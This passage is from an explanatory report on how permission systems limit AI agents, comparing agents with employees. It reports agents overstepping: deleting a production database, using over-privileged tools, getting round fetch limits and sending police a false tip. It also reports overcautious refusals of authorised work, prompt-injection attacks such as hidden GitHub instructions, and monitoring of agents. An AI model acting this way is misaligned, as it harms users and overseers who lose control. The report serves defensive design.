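But competence includes knowing local facts, and an agent usually starts with few of them. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the data security company Cyera, compares every agent session to the arrival of a new employee with no memory of the organization. An agent that knows enough may still lack restraint and use more access than its task needs. For example, it may use an administrator's tool on a server even after the company has told it that the server is live. Researchers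 have tested agents for both weaknesses.

### Missing local knowledge

*SudoBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of requests, one authorized and one not, that look identical without further information. When they lacked that information, the models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. They handled both correctly in 5.8%.

Even a highly skilled model could not have scored well, because the fact that distinguishes the two requests was missing. The more useful result is that the models went ahead more often than they held back.

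The models did much better when they were given the missing facts. In one group of tests, where the material the agent was reading contained hidden instructions, labels showing the source of each piece of text raised the share of pairs handled correctly from 6.2% to 49.6%. With the labels, the models refused 91.2% of the unauthorized requests but carried out only 58.0% of the authorized ones. Giving them every kind of information at once lowered the share of authorized requests they carried out to 53.8%, partly because they misread the list of what they were allowed to do. An agent that knows the rules therefore still makes many mistakes, but more of those mistakes block useful work than cause damage.

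*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes how coding agents behave when a task leaves out details. Across five combinations of model and coding tool, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, agents mostly guessed instead of failing. They crossed at least one boundary in between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs. Signs that an action could affect a lot of data barely made them less likely to act. Ignorance alone doesn't easily explain this, since a careful newcomer who sees that a mistake would do serious damage has a good reason to ask.

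Automated reviewers need local facts too. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) examines the permission checkers in three coding products. Many of the tasks involved canceling jobs, restarting services or deleting old branches of code, and each had a list of permitted targets. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones. The samples are small, but the miss rate is about three times the 17% in Anthropic's own test of overeager actions. Like a deletion on the wrong server, a command aimed at an unauthorized target doesn't look suspicious in itself.

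*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out the right permissions for themselves, using 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, the model read the instructions, looked at the environment and listed the files that an agent should be able to read, change or run. Programs then tested whether an agent could still finish the task under those permissions and whether an attack would succeed. The models left out some access that the tasks needed and granted some that the tasks didn't need. Telling a model to be stricter would therefore fix the second kind of error but probably worsen the first.

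### Which tools agents choose

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 544 scenarios, six of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites this result accurately, but the meaning of the 30% depends heavily on how the experiment worked.

Each scenario contains a task and six simulated tools, of which three are standard tools and three are risk tools that have broader access or skip a safeguard. For example, one task is to change an employee's manager. A standard tool does this through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications, while a risk tool writes directly to the employee database. Any of the six tools can complete the task alone. Two AI models judged whether each tool could do so, and human reviewers then discarded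 scenarios in which a standard tool could not.

The agent has five turns. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a message that the system is down for maintenance, but a second call to the same tool works. Yang and colleagues count the agent as over-privileged if it calls a risk tool before trying every standard tool.

Two small models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama 3.1 8B (55.9%), had the highest rates. The other four models above 30% were MiniMax-M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-v3.2. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Agents were most likely to choose tools that gave them administrator authority or bypassed a check, and least likely to choose tools that affected more people or systems than necessary.

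Most of the bad choices followed an error. GPT-5.2 was over-privileged in 53 scenarios. It picked a risk tool first in only five of them, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on eight models and removed the tool errors for some of them. Qwen3-8B was over-privileged in 56.6% of scenarios with errors and used a risk tool in 8.1% without them. The 30% figure therefore describes agents whose tools keep failing and doesn't measure how often agents overreach in ordinary use. Such failures are realistic, since PocketOS's agent looked for another token after a credential mismatch.

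The scoring rule also makes agents look better in one respect. Once an agent has tried all three standard tools, it can switch to a risk tool without the benchmark counting it, even though a second call to any standard tool would have worked. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues counted those cases as well, and the totals rose sharply for most models:

| Model | Over-privileged, original study | Over-privileged, repeat | Used a risk tool at any point, repeat |
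|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The repeat covered four of the six models that originally exceeded 30%, and only two of those four exceeded it again. Llama's rate fell by 43 percentage points on the same scenarios, partly because it often responded to an error in the repeat by calling a tool that didn't exist, which ended the run. The order of the other models is fairly stable, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

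### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues told agents to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before moving to a stronger one. This helped, but less after several calls had failed.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested whether it helps to show agents how powerful each tool is. They added a short label to every tool's description, giving its class (read, write or administer) and a power rating from 1 to 10. They ran each model with the instruction alone, the labels alone, both, and neither. As a control, they tried labels in the same format that gave only the tool's response time.

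The privilege labels alone reduced over-privileged choices on every model with much room to improve, by up to 19.3 percentage points. The response times didn't reduce them on any model, so the content of the labels mattered. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a risk tool. One of Qwen3.5-397B's tasks was to publish an article:

- With no help, it tried one standard tool, got an error and used a risk tool.
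- With labels, it tried all three standard tools, got three errors and used the same risk tool.
- With labels and the instruction, it tried the first standard tool again, and this worked.

With both kinds of help, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of the scenarios without any risk tool, up from 18.8%. It still used a risk tool in 39.3%. The labels separated the standard tools from the risk tools perfectly, which a company's own labels might not do. The two models tested kept most of the benefit when 30% of the costs were replaced with random numbers. This suggests that labels can still help if they contain some honest mistakes, but also that an agent may follow a false label written by an attacker.

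Yang and colleagues found that training had a larger effect than instructions. They showed small Qwen models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing with standard tools and penalized them for switching away from them too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) also trained a small model to use less authority. *Least-Privilege Post-Training for Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that the model's excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%.

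General safety training doesn't seem to be a substitute. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It cut one Qwen model's score for harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Changing an employee's manager is an acceptable request, so training a model only to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to avoid using excess privileges when it carries this one out.

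### What simulated tools leave out

In the benchmark, every standard tool can do the job. In real work, an agent often can't tell whether a weaker tool has failed temporarily or can't do the job at all, and switching to a stronger one may be right. Real tools also overlap less neatly, and real jobs take far more than five turns.

The simulations also don't test what caused the damage at PocketOS, where the agent used a token that nobody had given it. A model that behaves well with six clearly described tools might still do the same, and these experiments can't measure how often.

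Neither study gave the scenarios to people, so the results show that many agents lack restraint, but not that agents have less of it than employees do. A human administrator whose request has failed three times may well log in with a more powerful account too.

The models in both studies are also no longer the newest. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with ordinary documentation and no instruction to prefer the least powerful option. Tu and Tu describe the result as substantial over-privilege, so the problem persisted in those models.

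### Unintended actions on real websites

Evidence from outside simulations comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which the company published on October 9. It describes four kinds of behavior by its Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
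- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In those cases, the model couldn't finish the task within its limits, so it worked around them when it should have stopped.

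Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On July 18, it sent a police department a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Police systems marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) quotes the police as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

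Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Few people would need a specific rule against inventing a witness statement in a murder case. Missing local knowledge is a poor explanation for what the model did, because the page made clear what the form was for.

Two other sources give some idea of how often agents overstep. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It acted outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organizations. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's findings, reports that the company's monitoring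 of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, found it getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because a run contains many completions (single model outputs). The hacking test also encouraged aggressive behavior, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off, while the monitoring figure includes only detected cases. Even the low figure of 0.01% would amount to two completions a day for an agent that takes 20,000 actions a day, if each action is one completion.

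Anthropic's main response to the October cases was to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It also briefed the White House and notified the agencies. The company thinks stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly might have prevented some of the cases. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so it also relies on training and automated monitoring.

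### Where agents need tighter or looser permissions

**Deterrence.** Employees with broad access know they could lose their jobs or go to prison for misusing it. Some access control designs depend on this. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, suggested giving intelligence staff a budget of tokens to spend on risky access. Later versions relied on people spending carefully, because using up a budget quickly could lead to an audit. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa want to adapt these budgets for agents, but point out that "an agent has no fear of audit" and conclude that software has to enforce the budget.

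Deterrence doesn't work on AI agents, so they need tighter permissions, with a hard limit in places where an employee might get a warning and a later review. This difference is partial, because deterrence can also fail on people. The Akhter brothers had already served prison sentences for abusing government access. Another difference is that revenge motivated most of the saboteurs in the Secret Service's 2005 study but played no evident part in the agent accidents.

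An employer vets a job applicant through an interview, references and perhaps a criminal record check. It can test an AI agent on thousands of tasks before giving it any real access, then run more copies of the model that passed. For work that closely resembles the tests, this testing justifies looser permissions than a new employee would get.

An agent's test results may hold only for the exact setup that passed. When Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues added irrelevant response times to the tool descriptions, DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. A change like this would probably not make a person less trustworthy. A company should therefore return an agent to tight permissions and test it again after changing its model, instructions or tools.

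Leeson's losses grew for more than two and a half years, Muneeb Akhter deleted databases for 56 minutes, and an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. These cases exaggerate the difference in speed between people and agents, because a single bad command runs about equally fast whoever issues it, as GitLab's engineer found.

Agents work faster than employees mainly because they don't pause between commands. A supervisor who reviews an employee's work each evening may find a dozen mistakes, but an agent could have repeated its first mistake thousands of times by then. Agents therefore need tighter limits than employees on deleting, paying and sending, especially on how much they can do in an hour. Speed is a much weaker reason to restrict an agent that can only read public files.

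Identical copies of a model don't always make the same mistake. Claude Mythos 5 stayed within the intended scope in 34 of the 43 runs of AISI's test and overstepped in the other nine (21%). If a company ran ten copies, each with an independent 21% chance of overstepping, there would be a 90% chance that at least one did. But if their shared instructions contain a wrong fact that leads them to overstep, all ten may do so together.

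A group of agents therefore needs tighter permissions than the same number of employees. If each of 100 agents may delete ten records an hour, together they can delete 1,000, so the company needs a cap on the total as well as on each agent.

**Hidden instructions.** One piece of text on a web page can affect every AI agent that reads it, whereas the callers who deceived Twitter's employees in 2020 had to persuade them one at a time. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) says that any text a coding agent reads, including a comment in a program, can act as an instruction. It cites a study in which attacks using hidden instructions succeeded up to 84% of the time against coding editors on the market.

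Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe an agent that manages code on GitHub. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarize one project's open issues, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can access. In a reported attack, a public project contained instructions for an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them.

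An employee can usually read strangers' messages, open confidential files and send email in the same afternoon. An agent that can do all three can leak the files without anyone at the company making a decision. This is the strongest reason to give agents tighter permissions than employees, and a company should avoid giving an agent all three abilities in one session.

The evidence on whether AI agents stop to ask is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tool-selection scenarios without help. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the risk tools. A careful employee might do the same, although trying again would have worked. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, a closely related model, deleted PocketOS's database without asking.

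People don't reliably stop at obstacles either. The Dallas technician, for example, ignored two warnings. A company can loosen an agent's permissions once it has seen the agent stop at obstacles in the company's own systems. Until then, it should assume the agent will try to get around them and make sure no workaround gives the agent access to anything valuable.

### Ways in which agents are easier to limit

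Companies give people permissions by role because nobody has time to change an employee's access before every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out a new set of permissions each time. An agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. But Yan and colleagues found that models working out such permissions sometimes grant too much access and sometimes too little. A company could begin with fixed lists of permissions for common tasks and use a model only for unusual ones.

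The software around an agent can also stop an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor for agents that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An employer has an equivalent for an engineer at a keyboard only in the few systems it has built to ask for confirmation.

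A company can also keep and search a full record of what an agent read, wrote and did. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. No employer could examine its staff this closely, and most employees would object if it tried. But a complete record is useful only if somebody searches it properly, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents.

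Finally, a company can test in advance which permissions an agent doesn't need. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a system that runs coding agents on the same tasks under increasingly strict limits on network, file and administrator access, and measures how their success and costs change. To learn the same thing about employees, a company usually has to remove their access and wait for complaints.

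### Counts of agent-caused damage

Cyera's count of 188 agent accidents is the most widely quoted. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents between September 2023 and May 2026 from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online forums. They sorted the reports with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases of damage involving agents at work, including 188 in which an agent caused harm without an outside attacker.

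| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed safeguards or escalated privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| Silent corruption, such as invented records | 23 |
| Financial harm | 19 |

The rows add up to 218, 30 more than 188. Some cases may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. The cases range from robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers to complaints that individual users posted on GitHub. One user reported that Claude Code had moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between trading accounts without permission.

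Some of the descriptions are also outdated or disputed. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, but Railway later said it had recovered everything. They also attribute the Kiro outage to the agent, but Amazon denies that the agent caused it.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), which discusses the "AI insider", belongs to a series promoting Agent Guardian, a product the company launched that summer. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about a broad definition of damage, although several of the cases have good independent evidence.

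Cyera may also have missed far more cases than it wrongly included. Halamish and Tokarev say companies often keep such incidents quiet or never notice them. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the security company Token Security, 65% of organizations reported at least one security incident caused by AI agents in the past year, according to Claw Times. But respondents may have counted very small incidents, and Token Security also benefits from concern about agents.

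Public reports rose sharply from December 2025, after only 27 in the first 11 months of that year. Companies were adopting coding agents quickly at the time, so the increase doesn't show that a typical agent became more dangerous. As with human insiders, nobody has published the number of harmless cases, which is needed to calculate an accident rate for the organizations in Cyera's data. The 188 accidents would be about one in 5,300 tasks if agents there completed a million tasks in the period, or one in 53 million if they completed ten billion. Both totals are invented, and nothing in the public data shows which is closer.

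Hosting companies such as Railway could calculate a narrower rate, the share of agent-requested deletions that were mistakes, but they would need customers to report the mistakes.

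## How permission systems narrow what an agent may do

Without an accident rate, an organization can't predict how often its agents will make a damaging mistake, but it can limit what they can damage. It can narrow a tool grant at five levels. The table shows the levels for an imaginary agent that answers a shop's customer emails.

| Level | Broad grant | Narrow grant |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Read, send, forward and delete email; issue refunds | Read email; send replies |
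| Need at this step | Every tool, all the time | Sending becomes available only after the agent has opened a customer's message |
| Arguments | Any recipient | The customer who wrote |
| Data returned | The whole mailbox | The last ten messages in that conversation |
| Sub-agents | Everything the main agent has | A sub-agent that translates a message gets its text and no tools |

Software for building agents usually lets a developer choose which tools an agent can see but doesn't check the arguments the agent passes to them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found this gap in the default settings of all three. A developer who gives an agent a payment tool therefore has to add code to check that each payment's amount and recipient match what the user wanted.

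Outgoing data needs limits too, because an agent may send a service more than the service needs. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that removes unnecessary personal details from an agent's call before it goes out. Its 90 test scenarios used simulated models with preset behavior, so they show little about how much unnecessary data real agents send.

*Authority Is Not a String* proposes limiting sub-agents with a permission ceiling for the whole task. The host sets the ceiling before the agent has read any code or tool output, so instructions hidden in those can't influence it. When the main agent starts a sub-agent, it states the subtask and requests a grant, which must fall within the ceiling. The main agent still decides how much to request, and a careless one could request the full ceiling every time.

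### Why the rule sits outside the model

An instruction in a language model's prompt is one piece of text among many, and other text can outweigh it. A rule outside the model is ordinary code that checks a proposed call against a list and always returns the same result for the same call.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model trained never to do something still has some probability of doing it. If a model refuses a forbidden action 99% of the time, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

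*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) tested a medical application in which a policy file listed the tools each agent could use. According to its logs, the file blocked calls in 6 of 43 trials. The model had attempted those calls, so its own judgment would not have prevented them.

A fixed rule that permits a harmful call will permit it every time. The rule also covers only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that finds a stray access token may be able to bypass it.

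### Written rules checked at every call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a checking program between an agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may have, and the program blocks any call that no rule allows. In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. A language model reads the request and writes the first rule, which allows a search for Alice's email and nothing else.
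2. The agent finds the list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. These expand the agent's permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient, and the change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call. The agent receives an error message and goes on to post the summary.

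The model that proposes a change doesn't decide whether it counts as an expansion. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the current rules allow and *A(P′)* is the set that the new rules would allow, the change is automatic only when

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

A solver (a program that checks logical statements) tests this condition. A hijacked model can still ask for more permissions, but it can't add them unnoticed.

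Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hidden instructions in simulated banking, travel and office work. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the approver accepted every expansion of the agent's permissions, and agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The first set of rules, with no later changes, cut the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from basing rules on the user's request before the agent read anything else. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

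The main tests used GPT-4o, which is an old model. Only 6.8% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% succeeded with it, so the absolute benefit is smaller for a model that already resists hidden instructions. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones.

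*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) bases permissions on the data that a call would affect. An application arranges its data in a tree, for example a calendar by year, month and day. The user grants an action on one branch, such as creating events on October 15, 2026. An agent with only that permission can't read or delete the day's other events.

The application works out which data and actions each call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent has and runs the call only if nothing remains. If a call needs to read October 15 and 16 but the agent can read only the 15th, the 16th remains and AC4A refuses the call. The same permissions work for agents that use web pages.

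AC4A's demonstrations, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking, show that developers can build such a permission system, but they don't measure how much harm it prevents. AC4A also relies on each application to describe its calls correctly. If a calendar program labels a deletion as creating an event, AC4A will allow the deletion by any agent permitted to create events.

### Permissions worked out from the task

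Online services such as Gmail and Slack already divide access into scopes, so a permission system can choose among them for each task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a solver. The agent submits a list of the calls it plans to make. Each scope has a weight that increases with the number of operations it allows, and the solver finds the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers every call. The user can then allow any new scopes once, for the session or permanently, or refuse them.

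Choosing the narrowest scopes for a plan is difficult because several scopes may cover the same call, as they do for 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar. Suppose a plan has two calls. One scope covers the first call and permits three operations in all, another covers the second and permits five, and a third covers both and permits six. The third scope is the better choice because six is less than three plus five, but picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would miss it.

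MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and the agent gets a session token. MiniScope adds the credentials to a call only after checking that the user has granted the scope the call needs. This added 1% to 6% to the running time. When language models were asked to choose the scopes themselves, proprietary models found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. The tests used synthetic requests and ten real services.

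*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) questions whether a task has a single least grant, and notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. Two grants could each be enough for a task without either containing the other. For example, an agent might produce a report by reading every file in a project, or by reading one folder and creating a temporary copy of it. Which grant is "least" depends on whether the owner worries more about reading or writing, so choosing between them by counting operations is arbitrary.

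A scope for making payments allows any amount to any recipient. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that finer scopes can't fix this, because the right amount may depend on a figure nobody knows in advance. Their system, PAuth, has each service work out the exact call it should receive. In one example, the user signs a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

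1. Both banks receive the signed text. A language model at each bank translates it into a short program, and ordinary code extracts the calls that the bank should expect.
2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature, so the agent can't change the figure.
3. The agent asks Chase to make the payment and attaches Citi's signed answer. Chase checks that $1,200 is over $1,000 and divides it by four.
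4. Chase allows a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent requests $301 or another recipient, Chase asks the user.

PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in its tests and stopped all 634 altered calls. A quarter of the tasks needed at least five calls, so checking each call by hand would have been tedious.

PAuth requires every participating service to install it and run a language model, and each of those services can read the whole task. It also assumes that the request is unambiguous. This assumption suits a payment much better than a repair, because nobody can list the calls needed to fix a fault before finding its cause.

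### Tools that appear only when needed

A permission system can hide a tool from the agent instead of refusing calls to it. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) audits an agent's tools before deployment, then shows the agent only the tools each step requires.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, add a measure of risk. People label every tool with what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorization it needs. Software then looks for the cheapest route to the goal:

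*cost of a route = number of steps + λ × total risk*

Low-risk tools add 0 to the total risk, medium-risk tools add 1 and high-risk tools add 4. The operator sets λ, the weight given to risk. The software then hides any risky tool on the route that isn't yet authorized. For example, an agent replying to an email can't see the sending tool until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient, which text inside an email can't do.

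The system depends heavily on λ. Suppose a dangerous shortcut takes one step and a safe route takes four. With λ at 0.5, the shortcut scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, lower than the safe route's 4, so the software chooses it. The software then hides the tool the shortcut needs, and the task fails. With λ at 2, the shortcut scores 9 and the software takes the safe route. In the tests, the software failed half of the tasks that needed authorization at the lower setting and none at the higher one.

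Iyer and Babu also tested seven hosted models with hidden instructions. When the software chose which tools to show based on need alone, each model made a forbidden high-risk call in 25% of trials. When the software also considered risk, none did. The identical scores suggest that the selection of tools determined the result. The test confirms that the software hid the right tools, but it provides little evidence of how the models would behave if they were shown more tools.

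The authorizations can also be weak. In this benchmark, reading a file establishes approval to delete it. A company would want much stronger evidence before showing an agent a tool for deleting a production database.

### Privilege as a running cost

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues propose charging an agent's budget for the permissions it holds. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. Borrowed permissions expire automatically, and the agent can return them early to save its budget.

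Each minute of permission uses 1 unit of the agent's budget to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer. The credential issuer multiplies the total by 1.5 if the agent has one of the following, and by 3 if it has two: text from strangers, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. It refuses to grant all three, whatever the budget.

In an invented example, an agent has to repair a failing build in a public project that it already knows contains text from strangers. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Adding write permission raises the factor to 3, so the two permissions together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the agent holds both for 20 minutes, it uses 240 units. If it reads for six minutes, adds write permission for another six and then returns both, it uses 93, including a small number added for the second request.

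Parkinson and colleagues propose this without experiments, and nobody knows whether agents would economize. It is mildly encouraging that agents in the tool-selection tests made fewer over-privileged choices when labels showed how powerful each tool was. The hard limits would hold even if an agent ignored the prices.

| System | Who or what sets the limits | Where the check runs | What it can still let through |
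|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model, within any fixed rules people add | Between the agent and its tools | Harmful calls that fit the rules |
| AC4A | The user | Between the agent and an application | Calls that the application describes wrongly |
| MiniScope | A solver, with the user's approval | In the program that keeps the credentials | Any arguments within an approved scope |
| PAuth | Each service, from the user's request | At the service | Harm that the request itself asks for |
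| Risk-aware gating | People who label the tools | In the software that builds the menu | Bad arguments to an authorized tool |
| Elastic least privilege | The owner and the security team | At the issuer of credentials | Quick damage within the budget |

The measured results for stopping harmful calls come mostly from tests of attacks, not accidents. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that an agent exceeds its task only when hostile input prompts it to. Their system, SEAgent, labels agents, tools and databases and blocks forbidden paths between them. A rule might block the path from a guest's message to the front door lock. SEAgent stopped every attack in its tests, but the PocketOS agent overstepped without an attacker. A fixed rule would block the same call whatever caused it, but these tests don't show how many accidental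 calls the rules would catch.

### A grant for repairing a login fault

Suppose a shop's staging site has rejected correct passwords since yesterday's update, and a developer asks an agent to repair it. A gateway, a program between the agent and the shop's systems, enforces this grant:

| Part of the grant | Contents |
|---|---|
| Tools | Read logs, read code, edit code, run tests, deploy to staging. No command line |
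| Arguments | Staging only. Edits only in the login folder, on a separate copy of the code |
| Credential | A staging token that the gateway keeps and the agent never sees |
| Expiry | 15 minutes, renewable for up to two hours while the task is open |
| Caps | 500 log lines per request, 10 changed files, 5 deployments |
| Approvals | A second developer approves the repair before it joins the main code |
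| Logs | The gateway records every call and decision where the agent can't edit them |
| Sub-agents | Read logs and code, with the same expiry |

The agent begins by asking for the last 200 lines of the login log. Later, after a credential error, it tries to delete a database volume, as PocketOS's agent did. The gateway handles the two calls differently:

| Check | Read 200 log lines from staging | Delete the production volume |
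|---|---|---|
| Is the tool in the grant? | Yes | No. The gateway stops here and records the attempt |
| Do the arguments fit? | Yes | They would fail, because the volume is in production |
| Is the call within the caps? | Yes, 200 is below 500 | The grant sets no allowance for deletions |
| Does the token cover it? | Yes | It would fail, because the token works only in staging |
| What the agent receives | The log lines | An error explaining that the tool is unavailable |

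If someone later added a deletion tool by mistake, the argument check and the limits on the token would still protect production. The argument check would have to look up which environment the volume belongs to.

The grant could also let the agent reach production indirectly. The agent can write and deploy code, which the staging server then runs with its own permissions. If the server holds a production password, the agent's code could use it without another tool call. The machine that runs the tests poses the same risk. The shop has to remove production credentials from both machines and block their connections to production.

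The grant also blocks good repairs. Suppose the agent finds the fault in a shared folder, where yesterday's update set the length of every login session to zero. Changing one line would fix it, but the gateway allows edits only in the login folder. The agent has to stop and ask, and if it is working at night, the repair waits until morning.

The developer could approve an exception, but the shop should drop the folder limit because it causes refusals and adds very little safety. Edits to a separate copy of the code don't affect customers until the second developer approves them. The limit to staging also blocks some useful work, but it protects the live database.

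### Refusals, interruptions and badly written rules

The rate of wrongful refusals varies a lot between designs. Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs tools in isolation and lets a language model plan the work. IsolateGPT completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless work that used several tools. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent and rarely raised false alarms. An agent can therefore remain useful under strict protection, at least on benchmarks whose tasks resemble what the designers expected.

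Some systems ask the user about a call instead of refusing it, which is what Sharma and colleagues mean when they say that PAuth blocks a call. PAuth would ask if a user told an agent to email a balance to the third address in a contacts file, because the mail service can't predict what the file contains. The agent can avoid the interruption by looking up the address first and asking the user to confirm a request that includes it.

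In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. Progent needed approval for 6% of its rule changes on AgentDojo, but that figure leaves out everything the first set of rules already allowed, so the two rates don't show which system would interrupt a real user more. People approve most requests without much scrutiny, so keeping the rate low also helps safety.

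Zhu and colleagues argue that writing correct policies also takes considerable expertise, which most people connecting an agent to their email don't have. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Progent's handwritten rules, and warns that its automatic updates may loosen restrictions when tool results contain hostile text. Progent's solver prevents this as long as the approver doesn't accept a bad expansion of permissions. In tests that accepted every expansion, only 1.0% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, so bad approvals matter less for attacks than one might fear.

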